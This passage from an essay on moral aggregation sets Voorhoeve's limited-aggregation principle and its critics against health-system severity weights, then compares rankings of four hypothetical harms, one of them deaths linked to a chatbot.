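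Numbers sometimes seem to matter a great deal, which is a problem for views that refuse to add harms up. Many people would save thousands from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposes a principle to explain this, Aggregate Relevant Claims. Under this principle, we may add claims together only if each is serious enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Permanent confinement to bed is serious enough to count against a death, but a very minor harm is not, no matter how many people suffer it.

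Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, suggests judging whether a harm is serious enough to count by asking whether we could sympathise with someone who put their own claim to avoid it ahead of the strongest competing claim. We could sympathise with someone who let a stranger die to avoid a lifetime in bed, but not to avoid a headache. In a survey he reports, a substantial majority agreed with him both that many people being bedridden can outweigh a death and that minor harms can't.

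Critics of this middle position, such as Tomlin in *On Limited Aggregation*, have looked for cases where it fails. In one kind of case, a broken finger is serious enough to count against paralysis but not against death. Given a choice between saving one person from paralysis and 1,000 people from broken fingers, we might save the 1,000. But if one person facing death is added to each group, the fingers no longer count, so we should switch to the group with the person facing paralysis, even though we made the same addition to both groups.

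Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, objects more generally that many of the principles contractualists offer as alternatives to aggregation are themselves forms of it. She argues that the others work only in unusual cases like Jones's, because nearly every ordinary activity puts someone at a small risk of grave harm. If one possible death always outweighed any number of small benefits, even driving to the shops would be wrong.

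This problem is acute for the chatbot in case B. Each user starts the year with a one in 10 million chance of dying, and so has almost no reason to object. If each death shortens a life by 40 years, the average loss is about two minutes per user. But after a year, 80 people are dead, and each of them had the strongest objection anyone can have. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge before or after the harm occurs, and the ranking depends on the answer. The deaths in cases A and B come first if we judge by the outcome. If we judge by each person's prospects in advance, a claimant in case D with a substantial chance of losing her home comes well ahead of either.

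Health systems give severe illness extra weight without making it an absolute priority. Since 2022, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which decides which treatments are worth funding, has multiplied the healthy years a treatment provides by 1, 1.2 or 1.7, depending on severity. The highest weight is for patients who would otherwise lose at least 18 years of healthy life, or at least 95% of what they had left. The Dutch system has used larger differences, with a limit of €80,000 for each healthy year gained by the most severely ill and €20,000 for the least.

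If we apply the English weight of 1.7 for deaths to the four cases, case A rises from 400 to 680 DALYs, still below case D's 800. With the fourfold Dutch ratio, case A reaches 1,600 and overtakes case D. Case B stays first under both. A finite weight avoids the conclusion that one death outweighs any amount of lesser suffering, but someone has to choose it, and England and the Netherlands chose different ones.

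### The four cases compared

The table uses the assumptions above. Every death means 40 lost years of life, one in five claimants in case D is depressed for six months, 1% of viewers in case C are mildly anxious for a day, and the attack in case A threatens a country of 50 million people.

| Method | A: rare attack | B: chatbot deaths | C: false post | D: wrongly refused benefits | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
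| Deaths, *a* = 1 | 10 | 80 | 0 | 0 | B, A, then C and D equal |
| Deaths, *a* = 2 | 10,000 | 80 | 0 | 0 | A, B, then C and D equal |
| Total burden, in DALYs a year | 400 | 3,200 | 41 | 800 | B, D, A, C |
| Yearly risk of death per person | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 10 million | None | None | A, B, then C and D equal |
| Worst-off person, judged by the outcome | Death | Death | Misled for a day | Loses a home | A and B equal, then D, C |
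| Worst-off person, judged in advance | Loses about 4 minutes of life on average | Loses about 2 minutes of life on average | Likely to be misled for a day | Substantial chance of losing benefits | D, C, A, B |

In the worst-off rows, ranking C, A and B in advance requires assuming that being misled for a day is worse than losing a few minutes of life on average. Scanlon lets the number of people affected decide between groups facing equally serious harm, so he could break the tie between A and B by giving priority to B, where more people are expected to die.

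Better information would settle some of these disagreements. Investigators could narrow the estimates of how many deaths a chatbot contributes to, how many refused claimants become ill and how likely an attack is. They could also study the consequences of past disasters. If the panic, closed hospitals and economic damage after the attack in case A caused another 7,000 deaths, case A's expected toll would be 80 deaths a year, which would tie it with case B at *a* = 1. An exponent is a poor substitute for estimating these indirect deaths, because it gives every disaster of that size the same extra weight, whatever its real effects.

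Data about attacks or chatbots cannot determine whether, with those effects included, a thousand deaths together are worse than a thousand apart. The London Underground study, like the weights for depression and for severe illness, records what people value. That matters to an official who claims to be carrying out the public's wishes.

Some apparent disputes about values depend partly on facts. Whether to add up the small harms in case C is a moral question, but finding out whether they are all small takes evidence. Of the 50 million people who saw the false post, a few may have missed a vote or taken a dangerous remedy because of it. Their claims might be serious enough to weigh against the loss of a home, and nobody would know without asking them.
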